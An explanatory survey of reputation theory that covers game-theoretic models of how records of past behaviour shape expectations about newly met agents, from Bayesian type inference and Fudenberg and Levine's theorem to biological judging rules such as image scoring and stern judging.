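# Reputation and shared behavioural records as a basis for expectations about newly met agents

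## Records, expectations and reputation: the basic ideas

An agent's *reputation* is what others believe about its likely behaviour, based on what they can find out about its past. People rely on reputations when they buy from an unfamiliar shop or lend to a stranger. Online marketplaces and credit bureaus keep records of past conduct so that others can look them up, and developers have begun to build similar registries for AI agents. Economists, biologists and computer scientists study how such information affects behaviour, mostly using small games in which each agent either helps its partner or acts in its own interest.

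Suppose two agents, A and B, meet for the first time. A can read B's *record*, meaning stored information about B's past interactions, and has to decide whether to risk something on B. A would most like to know B's *strategy*, the rule for what B does in every situation it may face, including how it reacts to others. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, writes a strategy as a function from everything a player has done and observed so far to probabilities over its possible actions. A record contains only a few of the acts that this function produced, and very different rules can produce the same acts. For example, an agent with a spotless record may be kind to everybody or only to those who can hurt it.

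### Three games

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language-model agents, uses a version in which an agent that cooperates loses 1 and its partner gains 2. This is a form of the *donation game*, where each agent can give its partner a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. Adding 1 to every payoff of the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 gives the payoffs in *CoopEval*. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the gain from defecting may depend on what the partner does, whereas in the donation game it is always c.

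The *stag hunt* is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a deer only together, but who may each be tempted away by a passing hare. In Skyrms's version (*The Stag Hunt*, 2001), a shared deer is worth 4 to each hunter, hunting deer alone is worth nothing, and a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does.

| Payoff to one agent | Both cooperate | It cooperates alone | It defects on a cooperator | Both defect |
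|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Donation game (b = 2, c = 1) | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Stag hunt (cooperate = hunt deer) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The prisoner's dilemma, played once, has a single equilibrium, in which both agents defect. In the stag hunt, both hunting deer is an equilibrium, and so is both taking hares. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Moving from hares to deer would be one, since both hunters' payoffs would rise from 3 to 4, but the move is risky for whoever makes it first. If an agent believes its partner will hunt deer with probability p, its expected payoff from hunting deer is 4p, which exceeds the certain 3 from taking hares only if p is above 75%. As Skyrms points out, a hunter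 who thinks the other is equally likely to do either will take the hare.

### Types, priors and kinds of record

Since B could be following any of infinitely many strategies, A needs a shorter list. A *type* is a kind of agent that a partner might be, with its own strategy. The economist John Harsanyi introduced types into game theory in 1967, and computer scientists later used them in software that must work with unfamiliar partners. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, treat a type as a black box that takes the history of the interaction and returns a probability for each possible action. A *commitment type* is one that follows a fixed strategy even if it would gain by departing from it. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, gives the example of a firm whose technology ensures high effort in every period.

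A's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns to B's possible strategies before their first interaction. Harsanyi assumed that players know the true distribution of types, an assumption other theorists disputed at the time. Albrecht and colleagues drop this assumption. In their simulations, the prior can significantly affect an agent's payoffs even in the long run, and the size of the effect depends on how far ahead the agent plans.

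Records differ in what information they include. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) defines a record system as a set of possible records and a rule for updating them after each encounter. In the most general case, the update can depend on both agents' current records and actions. A *first-order record* depends only on the agent's own past actions, while a *second-order record* also depends on what partners did to the agent in the same interactions. Clark and colleagues cite eBay as a first-order system because buyers learn nothing about how a seller's earlier customers behaved. Airbnb is closer to a second-order system because users can look up the feedback that a prospective partner left about others.

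The difference matters because in a first-order record, a defection against a cheat looks the same as an unprovoked one, which limits the cooperation such records can sustain. The term "second-order" has no standard meaning. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, follows biologists in using it for rules that consider the partner's reputation rather than what the partner did in that encounter.

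Agents can use information about the past in two ways. *Direct reciprocity* means treating a partner according to how that partner treated you, which requires only memory. An example is tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. *Indirect reciprocity* means treating a partner according to how that partner treated others. It requires information to pass between strangers, and a *judging rule* that determines whether an observed act makes the actor's reputation good or bad. Models usually reduce reputation to this single label. In the donation game of *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), for instance, a player sees its opponent's label only with a certain probability, and otherwise treats the opponent as good.

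### What a record is evidence of

A can use B's record to predict what B will do. Other agents' records also help, because they show what a typical member of the population does. When B is a *newcomer*, an agent that enters a group with no record, A has only those other records to rely on. Some models represent these inferences separately. Each player in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) has one setting for how readily it gives a good reputation to somebody without a history, and another for how readily it revises its opinion of everyone else after an encounter with one partner.

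There is some evidence that people learn on both levels. In *From partners to populations*, Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021) model speakers who have expectations about each particular listener and, above these, a general expectation drawn from all the listeners they have met. In the experiments that motivated the model, one person repeatedly describes odd figures to another, and a phrase like "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" soon shrinks to "martini". When Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced the listener after six rounds, speakers went back to long descriptions. Fay and colleagues had groups of eight people communicate by drawing and saw the same reset at first, but after several changes of partner, people began to use their established drawings with new partners. Fay's team had only four groups. Nobody in these tasks had anything to gain from misleading a partner, so although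 the findings support this two-level account of learning, they are not evidence about trust.

A record may also reveal which *convention* a group follows. A convention is one of several possible equilibria, and members keep to it because each expects the others to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives driving on the right in the United States as an example. The philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 book shaped the modern account, was interested in situations that recur across a population with different individuals each time. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* mentions one of his examples, a town's convention for what to do when a telephone call is cut off. A visitor who knew how a few dozen such calls had gone would know whether to ring back or wait, without learning anything about the other person's character. Similarly, an agent that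 has never hunted deer may come from a group where nobody does, and it might start hunting soon after joining a group of hunters.

Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, find a similar division in the theory of reputation. Some theorists use the word to describe an equilibrium in which players cooperate as long as nobody has defected, and whoever defects "loses" a reputation. Past behaviour then predicts future behaviour in some equilibria and not in others. Other theorists start from uncertainty about players' types, so that every act changes the probabilities observers assign to those types. In the standard repeated game without that uncertainty, the game that remains after any history is identical to the original one, so even if a firm has worked hard a hundred times, the theory gives customers no reason to think hard work more likely now than at the start.

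### A worked example

Suppose a population contains reciprocators, who cooperate 90% of the time, and exploiters, who cooperate 20% of the time. B's record shows three cooperations and one defection. A reciprocator would produce those four acts, in the order they occurred, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0729, and an exploiter would do so with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0064. A reciprocator is therefore about eleven times as likely as an exploiter to produce this record.

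Bayes' rule combines this ratio with the prior. A multiplies the prior probability of each type by the probability that the type would produce the record, and divides by the sum over both types. If half the population are reciprocators,

P(reciprocator | record) = (0.5 × 0.0729) / (0.5 × 0.0729 + 0.5 × 0.0064) ≈ 0.92.

The chance that B cooperates next time is then 0.92 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.2, or about 84%. If only one agent in ten is a reciprocator, the same record raises the probability that B is one from 10% to only 56%, and the chance that B cooperates next time is 59%.

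| Reciprocators in the population | Chance that a newcomer cooperates | Chance that B is a reciprocator | Chance that B cooperates next | Expected payoff from hunting deer with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 92% | 84% | 3.4 |
| 10% | 27% | 56% | 59% | 2.4 |

If the game is the stag hunt, A should hunt with B in the better population and take the hare in the worse one, even though B's record is the same in both. Given that record, hunting with B breaks even at a prior of about 24%. Hunting with an agent that has no record is worth the risk only where reciprocators make up at least 79% of the population, so A should not hunt with newcomers in either population.

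Each cooperation in the record multiplies the odds that B is a reciprocator by 4.5, and each defection divides them by 8. One more cooperation would have made B worth hunting with even in the worse population, and so could some context for the defection. If B's single defection was against a known defector, and reciprocators, who can also read records, defect on such partners 90% of the time, while exploiters defect on them 80% of the time, as they do on everyone, then the defection counts very slightly in B's favour. To see this, A needs a record of the most general kind, which also includes the partner's own record at the time; a second-order record shows only how the partner acted towards B in that encounter. With the fuller record, A would put the chance that B is a reciprocator at 92% even where only a tenth of the population are.

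### When a better opinion changes the best action

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, this arithmetic doesn't affect what A should do. If B cooperates with probability p, A expects 2p from cooperating and 1 + 2p from defecting, so defecting is better by 1 at every value of p. A good record for B raises A's expected payoff, but a selfish A will defect whether B is probably a reciprocator or probably an exploiter.

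Cooperating can benefit A through its effect on A's own record. A gains 2 each time a later partner cooperates with it, so giving up 1 today is worthwhile if A can expect this to bring more than half an extra act of cooperation over the rest of its life, counting distant acts for less. According to Tewolde and colleagues, this requires that players see enough of their co-players' past interactions and are likely to play again, possibly with someone else.

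Skyrms traces the idea to Hobbes's reply to the "Foole", who sees no reason to keep his word. Hobbes answered that no society would knowingly admit someone who breaks it. Skyrms works out the simplest case, with a fixed pair of players. In each round of his prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. After every round there is a 60% chance of another. Each player either always defects or follows "Trigger", which cooperates until the partner defects and then always defects. Over the whole relationship, two Trigger players can expect 7.5 each and two defectors 5 each, while a defector who meets Trigger can expect 7 and the Trigger player 4. These payoffs form a stag hunt, so the better strategy again depends on what a player expects the partner to do. Trigger is better for anyone who thinks the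 partner is at least two-thirds likely to be playing it too. If the chance of another round falls below one half, the game is again a prisoner's dilemma, and defecting is best against either strategy.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The worked example assumes that the record is true. Wolitzky notes that a trader who fears a bad rating in return may not report being cheated. A dishonest trader may also invent a good history.

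It also assumes that past and future situations are alike. Three small favours are weak evidence about a large one. The cooperation rates of the two types can also change, since an exploiter who knows that strangers will read its record has a reason to behave well while the record is short. A's list of types may also be incomplete. According to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of methods for predicting other agents, an agent that updates its beliefs can often identify the right type after a few observations, provided that the list includes that type or a sufficiently similar one. An agent that cooperates on small matters and cheats on large ones is neither a reciprocator nor an exploiter as defined above, but A's calculation would still give it a 92% probability of being a reciprocator.

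Finally, the B that A meets has to be the agent that earned the record. On many platforms an agent with a bad history can return under a new name, so, in Wolitzky's account, its prospects never fall below a newcomer's. One party may also run several *Sybil identities*, accounts that appear independent of one another. Where re-entry is easy, former cheats are likely to be over-represented among agents with no history, so A should give a newcomer a lower prior than the population average.

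## Theory: one long-lived agent whose record every newcomer can read

The worked example left out how being on record affects an agent's behaviour. Economists have mostly studied this in settings with one long-lived agent and a series of newcomers. Each newcomer deals with the agent once, cares only about that encounter, and can see what the agent did before.

### The chain store paradox

Reinhard Selten posed the original puzzle in 1978. A chain store faces a series of potential competitors, one per period. Each decides whether to enter the market, and the store either fights or accommodates those that do. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) presents a version in which the store loses 1 by fighting, gets 0 by accommodating, and earns more than 1 whenever an entrant stays out. An entrant loses 1 if the store fights, gains b if it accommodates, and gets 0 by staying out.

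If everyone knows how many entrants there will be, the store has no reason to fight the last one, since no one is left to scare off. The last entrant will therefore enter whatever happened before, so the store has no reason to fight the second-to-last either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier entrant, so every competitor enters and the store never fights. This result is surprising because it seems obvious that the store should fight early entrants to scare off the rest. Wolitzky asks what entrant 101 of 1,000 should do after seeing the store fight the first 100. According to the argument, it should still enter, although the prediction that the store won't fight has just failed 100 times.

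Kreps, Wilson, Milgrom and Roberts resolved the paradox in 1982 by assuming a small probability that the store is a "tough" commitment type that always fights. Ordinary stores then can't all accommodate from the start. If they did, later entrants would take a single fight as proof that a store was tough and stay out, so an ordinary store would want to fight too.

Suppose b = 1, so that an entrant stays out if it thinks a fight is more than 50% likely. Only a tough store fights the last entrant, so that entrant stays out if the probability that the store is tough is above 1/2. Suppose this probability is below 1/2 when the second-to-last entrant decides. If ordinary stores always fought that entrant, the last entrant would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway. If they never did, a fight would prove toughness and keep the last entrant out, which would gain an ordinary store more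 than it lost by fighting. In equilibrium, an ordinary store therefore fights just often enough that a fight raises the probability of toughness to exactly 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the overall chance of a fight is then twice the current probability of toughness, so the second-to-last entrant stays out if that probability is above 1/4.

The threshold halves with each step back. For the seventh entrant from the end it is 1/128, which is below 1%. If the prior probability of a tough store is 1%, only the last six entrants have any reason to enter, whether there are ten entrants or a thousand. Earlier entrants stay out because an ordinary store would probably fight them to protect its reputation.

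### Fudenberg and Levine's theorem

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) gives a much more general result. The agent has a *discount factor* δ, meaning that it values a payoff next period at δ times the same payoff now, and it is patient if δ is close to 1. Its *Stackelberg action* is the one it would choose if it could publicly commit to a single action before newcomers respond, and its *commitment payoff* is what it would then earn per period. Suppose newcomers give some positive probability, however small, to a type that always plays this action. Then in every equilibrium, the agent's average payoff is at least a bound that approaches the commitment payoff as δ approaches 1.

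*The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) uses a standard example in which a firm chooses its effort while a customer chooses between an expensive and a cheap product. Each cell lists the firm's payoff first.

| | Customer buys expensive | Customer buys cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Firm makes high effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm makes low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The firm earns 1 more from low effort whatever the customer buys, so in a single encounter the firm and the customer each get 1. A firm that could bind itself to high effort would sell the expensive product and earn 2. If the encounters repeat and customers are certain that the firm is ordinary, a patient firm may average anything from 1 to 2, depending on the equilibrium. The theorem rules out averages appreciably below 2.

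The proof asks what the firm would get by making high effort in every period. Let μ be the probability that customers currently give to the commitment type, and p the probability they give to high effort in the coming period. The commitment type makes high effort for certain, so after customers observe high effort, Bayes' rule gives

new μ = μ / p.

The firm's reputation μ therefore never falls. Whenever customers had given high effort a probability below some level q, it rises by a factor of at least 1/q. After n such periods it is at least the prior divided by qⁿ, and since no probability can exceed 1,

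n ≤ log(prior) / log(q).

With a prior of 1% and q = 0.9, the right-hand side is 43.7, so there can be at most 43 periods in which customers are less than 90% sure of high effort. These periods needn't come first or in a row. The prior matters little because it enters only through its logarithm. Lowering it to one in a million raises the limit only to 131.

In every other period, customers are at least 90% sure of high effort. If that is enough for them to buy the expensive product, the firm earns 2. In the worst case, the 43 bad periods all come first, when they matter most, and the firm earns nothing in them. Its average payoff is then 2δ⁴³. Since the firm could follow this plan in any equilibrium, its equilibrium payoff can't be lower. Manea's *Reputation* (2016) gives the general bound, which puts weight δⁿ on the commitment payoff and 1 − δⁿ on the worst payoff from the commitment action.

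Customers with the payoffs in the table buy the expensive product if high effort is more than 50% likely, which reduces the limit to six periods. The next table compares them with warier customers who require a 90% likelihood.

| Discount factor | Guaranteed average, 50% customers | Guaranteed average, 90% customers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 1.88 | 1.30 |
| 0.999 | 1.99 | 1.92 |

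The firm can always get at least 1 by never trying, so for an impatient firm with wary customers the guarantee is worthless.

Customers come to expect high effort, which is enough to make them buy, but as Wolitzky points out, they may never become convinced that the firm is the commitment type. The proof requires newcomers who care only about their own encounter, and it can fail when two long-lived agents both build reputations, even if they want the same outcome.

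### Why a high payoff doesn't imply good behaviour

The theorem establishes what the firm could earn by always exerting high effort, but in equilibrium the firm may do something else that earns it at least as much. Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, work out how often a patient agent must play its best commitment action. The minimum is just often enough to give the agent its commitment payoff on average when newcomers always respond in their own interest.

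For the firm above, this minimum is one third. Suppose that in two thirds of periods customers expect high effort with probability 1/2, which is just enough for them to buy the expensive product. The firm averages 2.5 in those periods. In the remaining third it makes low effort, customers buy the cheap product, and it earns 1. Its average across all periods is 2, the same as if it had always made high effort, but customers average only 1.33 instead of 3. In other equilibria the firm always makes high effort, and the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium a market will reach. If customers bought the expensive product only when high effort was at least 75% likely, the minimum frequency of high effort would rise to 60%.

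### Noisy records

Customers usually see a review rather than the firm's effort. Suppose high effort produces a good review 90% of the time and low effort 30% of the time. If customers know that the firm is ordinary, its equilibrium payoff is at most 1.83 by the formula in Vong's paper, because even a hard-working firm gets some bad reviews and customers must respond to them to give it a reason to work hard. Fudenberg and Levine showed in 1992 that a small chance that the firm is a commitment type still guarantees a patient firm a payoff of nearly 2.

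However, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in 2004 that under this kind of noise an ordinary firm's reputation eventually wears away. After a long run of good reviews, one bad review hardly changes what customers expect, so the firm can slack off at little risk. Such lapses may be rare, but they keep happening, and the reviews eventually make customers practically certain that the firm isn't the commitment type. This is compatible with the payoff guarantee because the guarantee is about an average taken from the beginning, and for any given δ the distant future contributes almost nothing to that average.

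Vong shows that a small error in customers' beliefs can remove the payoff guarantee. Suppose customers believe that a committed firm would get good reviews 91% of the time, when constant high effort actually yields 90% and no behaviour by the firm can produce 91%. Over a long record, the reviews of a firm that always makes high effort will look more like those of an ordinary firm that is working hard than like those of the committed firm customers imagine. A patient firm can then earn at most 1.83, as if there were no commitment type, however small the customers' error is.

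An error is less damaging if the firm can match what customers expect. For instance, a commitment type that makes high effort 80% of the time might get good reviews 78% of the time. If customers wrongly expect good reviews 79% of the time, an ordinary firm can match that by making high effort about 82% of the time and can still build a reputation. Vong's result is most worrying where people treat any complaint as proof that a firm isn't committed, since even the best firm will sometimes receive complaints.

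### How reputations can last

Reputations can survive noise if the agent's type may change. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012) assume a small chance each period that the firm's type is drawn afresh, as might happen under new management. Customers can then never be certain that the firm is still ordinary, so it can always rebuild its reputation through good conduct. From any point on, the firm has the same guarantee as a new firm whose initial reputation is the prior multiplied by the chance of a change. With a 1% prior and a change once in a thousand periods, that initial reputation is one in 100,000. In the noise-free count above, the limit would rise from 43 periods to 109, which matters little to a patient firm.

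Another possibility is that customers see only what the firm did in the last K periods. Liu and Skrzypacz (2014) study this case in a game where the firm gains more from exploiting customers who trust it more. After the firm exploits a customer, trust falls and then recovers gradually, at the rate that leaves the firm indifferent between exploiting again and waiting. Once the last K periods are clean, the firm exploits its customers again, so a spotless record in this model is a sign of imminent exploitation.

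*Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2022) assumes that customers see how many times the seller chose high and low effort in the last K periods, but not in what order. It also assumes that the seller is less tempted to shirk when customers trust it, the opposite of Liu and Skrzypacz's assumption. Under these conditions, a patient seller is guaranteed nearly its commitment payoff even if K is 1, but customers are guaranteed nearly their best possible outcome only if K is below a certain cutoff.

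A longer record can hurt the customers who read it, because more of them see each lapse but each has less reason to act on it. Suppose customers trust any seller they think is at least 80% likely to make high effort, and a seller shirks once every ten periods. A customer who sees one lapse in the last ten periods knows that the seller isn't the commitment type. But she doesn't know when the lapse occurred, so she puts the chance of another one now at about 10% and trusts the seller anyway. The seller loses nothing by shirking and keeps doing it. If customers saw only three periods and the seller shirked once in three, they would put the chance at one in three and stop trusting the seller.

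Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, let observers dismiss the agent. Their example is a politician whom voters can replace with a random draw from a pool of good types, who always work, and opportunists. If effort is not much of a burden, performance is easy to judge and politicians are patient, there is an equilibrium in which even opportunists always work. There are also equilibria in which shirking recurs forever, because voters sometimes dismiss a politician with a good reputation when they expect a newcomer to work harder. When no equilibrium keeps opportunists working all the time, the long run is, surprisingly, better, because every opportunist eventually loses office and voters end up keeping a good type forever. Long records can therefore help select good agents, although this may take many bad terms.

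### Dependence on the types people imagine

The 1982 result depends on which commitment type might exist. A small chance that the store always accommodates would change nothing. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, a small chance that each player is committed to tit-for-tat produces cooperation until near the end. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) generalised the point for games in which all players are long-lived. They showed that almost any outcome that is better for everyone than an equilibrium of the single encounter can be sustained for most of a long enough game. Each player need only have a small probability of being a type that plays its part in that outcome until someone deviates and then reverts to the single-encounter equilibrium, because ordinary players will imitate that type. A theorist can therefore explain almost any such outcome by assuming the right unlikely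 type.

Much of this criticism does not apply to Fudenberg and Levine's theorem, which holds whatever other types the prior contains, as long as it includes one that always plays the best commitment action. But the best commitment may be conditional, such as fighting only when attacked, and newcomers may not be able to identify it from a record of actions alone.

Luo and Wolitzky (2025), in *Marginal Reputation*, study an agent that wants to deter attacks. It detects attacks imperfectly, and newcomers can see how often it fought in the past but not what it had detected each time. An agent that fights half the time may be retaliating against attackers, or it may be fighting at random, which deters nobody. Luo and Wolitzky show that a patient agent gets the full benefit of deterrence if fighting lowers its payoff less after a detected attack than after a quiet period. An agent that had to fight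 a given number of times would then choose to fight after detected attacks, and newcomers can work this out. If fighting lowers its payoff less in quiet periods, the agent would rather fight then, and its reputation is nearly worthless when commitment types are rare. With 90% accurate detection and a payoff loss of 0.5 from fighting after a detected attack, the agent is assured a payoff of about 0.9 per period in the first case and gets about 0.55 in the second.

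Even the favourable case requires assumptions about newcomers' prior beliefs. If they also consider it possible that the agent is a type that fights at random, but as often as the retaliating type, they must think this sufficiently less likely than the agent being the retaliating type.

### Bad reputation

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models an agent whose wish to look good destroys all the value of dealing with it. This can happen when clients see what the agent did but not whether it was the right thing to do.

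In one example, a mechanic's customers can't tell whether a car needs a new engine or a tune-up, each of which is the right repair half the time. The motorist gains 1 from the right repair and loses 2 from the wrong one. A dishonest mechanic always replaces the engine, while an honest one wants the best for the motorist but also cares about future business. If honest mechanics always did the right repair, a motorist would hire any mechanic whose probability of being dishonest was below two-thirds.

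Each new engine on the record would double the odds that the mechanic is dishonest. If a mechanic is already more than 50% likely to be dishonest, one more engine would push the probability past two-thirds and end the business. A tune-up would prove the mechanic honest, so a patient honest mechanic in this position would do one whatever the car needed. But a tune-up is wrong half the time, so the motorist would lose 0.5 on average. Motorists who understand this avoid any mechanic more than 50% likely to be dishonest. The same reasoning then applies to mechanics just below 50%, and the threshold falls to one third, then one fifth, and eventually to nothing. As a result, even a very small suspicion of dishonesty leaves honest mechanics without customers.

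Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee doesn't help here because motorists who stay away learn nothing about what the mechanic would have done. According to Luo and Wolitzky, later work found that adding good commitment types to the model doesn't restore the commitment payoff. Ely and Välimäki do show that the loss is avoidable if all parties have long-run objectives. A motorist who expects to return has some reason to hire the mechanic now to learn whether he is honest.

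### Erased and selective records

An agent may also be able to alter its record. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models a seller who may be honest or opportunistic. An honest seller always supplies good products and never deletes anything. An opportunistic seller can supply bad products and erase the evidence, for example by bribing a customer to remove a review, and doing both costs less than supplying good products. Customers see what remains of the record, but not how long the seller has been in business or how much has been erased.

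A long good record still earns trust in this model, and an opportunist that has one can do better than its commitment payoff. Yet if sellers stay in the market long enough, an opportunist's expected payoff at the start is close to what it would get with no reputation at all, for two reasons. First, an opportunist can always cheat, erase the evidence and keep its present standing, so it will supply a good product only if one more good entry raises its prospects substantially. Its prospects can't keep rising by large steps, so it must reach full trust after a limited number of entries. Second, a short clean record may belong to a new honest seller or to an old opportunist that has erased most of its history. The longer sellers stay, the more old opportunists there are, and the more entries customers need to be convinced. Eventually customers need more entries than an opportunist is willing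 to earn, and most opportunists reveal themselves at the start.

The damage also occurs when everyone is long-lived and changes partners. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei finds that when players can add signals to their records or remove them, those who expect to live long enough almost never cooperate.

Better transmission of records doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) models a chain of agents who each receive some evidence, act on it and choose which pieces to pass on. Agents can't forge evidence, but each benefits if the next one is optimistic. As messages become more likely to get through, agents become more selective, and in the limit they conceal everything except the most favourable signals.

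## Theory: rules for judging a stranger by past acts

Biologists have modelled reputation in large populations where everyone's behaviour is recorded and players rarely meet the same partner twice. These players reason much less than Pei's customers. They label one another good or bad according to a judging rule and use the labels to decide whom to help. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, because successful players leave more offspring or because others copy them. A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative does better.

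Most of these models use a one-sided version of the donation game, in which the two players are randomly assigned the roles of donor and recipient, and only the donor chooses whether to help. The examples below use a benefit b of 2 and a cost c of 1 unless stated otherwise.

### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, gave each player a score that starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when it refuses. Each player also has a threshold, and helps any recipient whose score is at least that high. In one simulation, 100 players with random thresholds met in 125 random pairs per generation, and each act of help added b = 1 to the recipient's payoff and took c = 0.1 from the donor's. Each player had only 2.5 encounters on average, so direct reciprocity could play almost no part. After 166 generations every player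 had a threshold of zero, and so helped anyone who had helped at least as often as refused.

A simpler version of the model allows an exact analysis. A player's label is good if it helped the last time it was a donor and bad if it refused. "Discriminators" help good recipients and refuse bad ones, while defectors never help. A discriminator knows the recipient's label with probability q and otherwise assumes that it is good. Discriminators can resist defectors only if

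q > c/b.

A donor that helps gives up c and gets a good label until its next turn as donor. Before then, it will be a recipient once on average. If it had a bad label, it would lose b whenever its partner knew the label, which happens with probability q. The good label is therefore worth q × b, and helping is worthwhile only if this exceeds c. With b = 2 and c = 1, players must know their partners' labels more than half the time.

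Players must also live long enough to benefit from the label. The average number of rounds in a lifetime has to exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), which is 3 if players always know the label, 5 if they know it 75% of the time and 11 if they know it 60% of the time. In the simulation, where helping requires less sacrifice, 1.2 rounds are enough.

Knowing a partner's label gets harder as a group grows. When Nowak and Sigmund let about ten randomly chosen players watch each encounter, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. The larger groups had proportionally more encounters, but each player saw a smaller share of them.

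Nowak and Sigmund report that if indirect reciprocity works at all, the most successful discriminators always give unknown partners the benefit of the doubt. Panchanathan and Boyd likewise conclude in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) that selection should favour trust between strangers where indirect reciprocity has evolved. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, each player keeps one identity for life, so nobody can claim the benefit of the doubt again by returning under a new name.

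### Why image scoring undermines itself

Image scoring counts every refusal against the donor, even a refusal to help a defector. If everyone else discriminates, a player who refuses a bad recipient saves 1 but can expect to lose 2q later. Refusing a good recipient has the same consequences, because later partners look only at what the donor did. The player should therefore help everyone if q is above one half and no one if q is below it. Cooperation depends on players discriminating between good and bad recipients, but no player gains by doing so.

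Leimar and Hammerstein made this objection in 2001. In their simulations, selection eliminated image scoring unless chance very strongly influenced which strategies spread, or unless helping reduced the helper's fitness very little.

The weakness already appears in Nowak and Sigmund's results. In a population without defectors, discriminators and unconditional cooperators both help every time and earn the same, so only chance changes their shares. With b = 2, c = 1, labels that everyone knows and ten rounds per lifetime, defectors can invade once discriminators fall below 61% of the population. In the long simulations, cooperation and defection alternated in endless cycles. Cooperative periods lasted much longer without unconditional cooperators, because their help had allowed defectors to return.

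Mistakes make matters worse. If all players discriminate and know every label, but 1% of intended acts of help fail, each player whose help fails gets a bad label. The next donor to meet that player refuses to help and gets a bad label too, as does whoever refuses that donor. Adding this error to Nowak and Sigmund's equations makes the share of good labels fall by 0.5% per round, so it halves about every 138 rounds and never recovers. Panchanathan and Boyd concluded that indirect reciprocity can't be based on image scoring once players make errors. Berger and Grüne (2016), in *On the stability of cooperation under indirect reciprocity with first-order information*, note that the analytical work behind this conclusion covers the simplest case, with only two possible scores.

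### Standing and the leading eight

In 1986 the economist Robert Sugden described the idea of *standing*, under which a justified refusal to help does not harm the refuser's reputation. The rule now known as simple standing gives a donor a bad reputation only for refusing a good recipient. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) studied a stricter rule that also gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps a bad recipient. This rule emerged in their simulations through mutation and selection, both within and between groups. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) examined the "Staying" rule, under which a donor's reputation does not change when the recipient is bad.

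| Donor's act | Recipient's reputation | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps | Bad | Good | Good | Bad | No change |
| Refuses | Bad | Bad | Good | Good | No change |

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara all start with good reputations and follow stern judging. Cara refuses to help Ann, which makes Cara bad. Bob then meets Cara and refuses to help her. He stays good, so Ann helps him when they meet. Cara saves 1 point by refusing Ann but misses the 2 points she would have gained from Bob's help. She can recover her reputation by helping Ann or Bob once. Bob has no reason to help Cara, since he would lose 1 point and become bad as well.

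Under image scoring, the same events end differently. Bob's refusal gives him a bad label, so Ann refuses him and gets one too. All three now have bad labels, and none of them will ever help again.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa systematically searched for stable rules that support cooperation. The judgement could depend on the donor's act, the donor's previous reputation and the recipient's reputation, which gives eight possible situations and therefore 256 judging rules. They combined these with 16 rules for when to help. Eight of the 4,096 combinations were evolutionarily stable and supported cooperation even when b was only slightly larger than c.

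These "leading eight" agree on five of the eight situations. Helping a good recipient earns a good reputation and refusing to help earns a bad one, whatever the donor's own reputation. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. The rules differ when a good donor helps a bad recipient, and when a bad donor helps or refuses one. Each of these three situations can be judged either way, which gives the eight rules. Of the eight, only simple standing and stern judging ignore the donor's own reputation. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026), rules more complex than these two add negligible cooperation.

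*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* finds that all eight cooperative strategies can also persist when players learn them instead of inheriting them, if players almost always know each other's reputations and the discount factor exceeds c/b.

Biologists call simple standing and stern judging "second-order" rules, and *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) uses "third-order" for rules that consider the donor's reputation as well as the recipient's. A second-order *record* doesn't help here because the recipient takes no action in the one-sided donation game. To apply stern judging, an observer must know the recipient's reputation at the time, which depended on the reputations of the people the recipient had met.

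### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone shares the same opinion of each player. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares this to a central authority whose verdicts the whole population adopts. Without such an authority, people may watch different encounters or misinterpret what they see, so their opinions start to differ.

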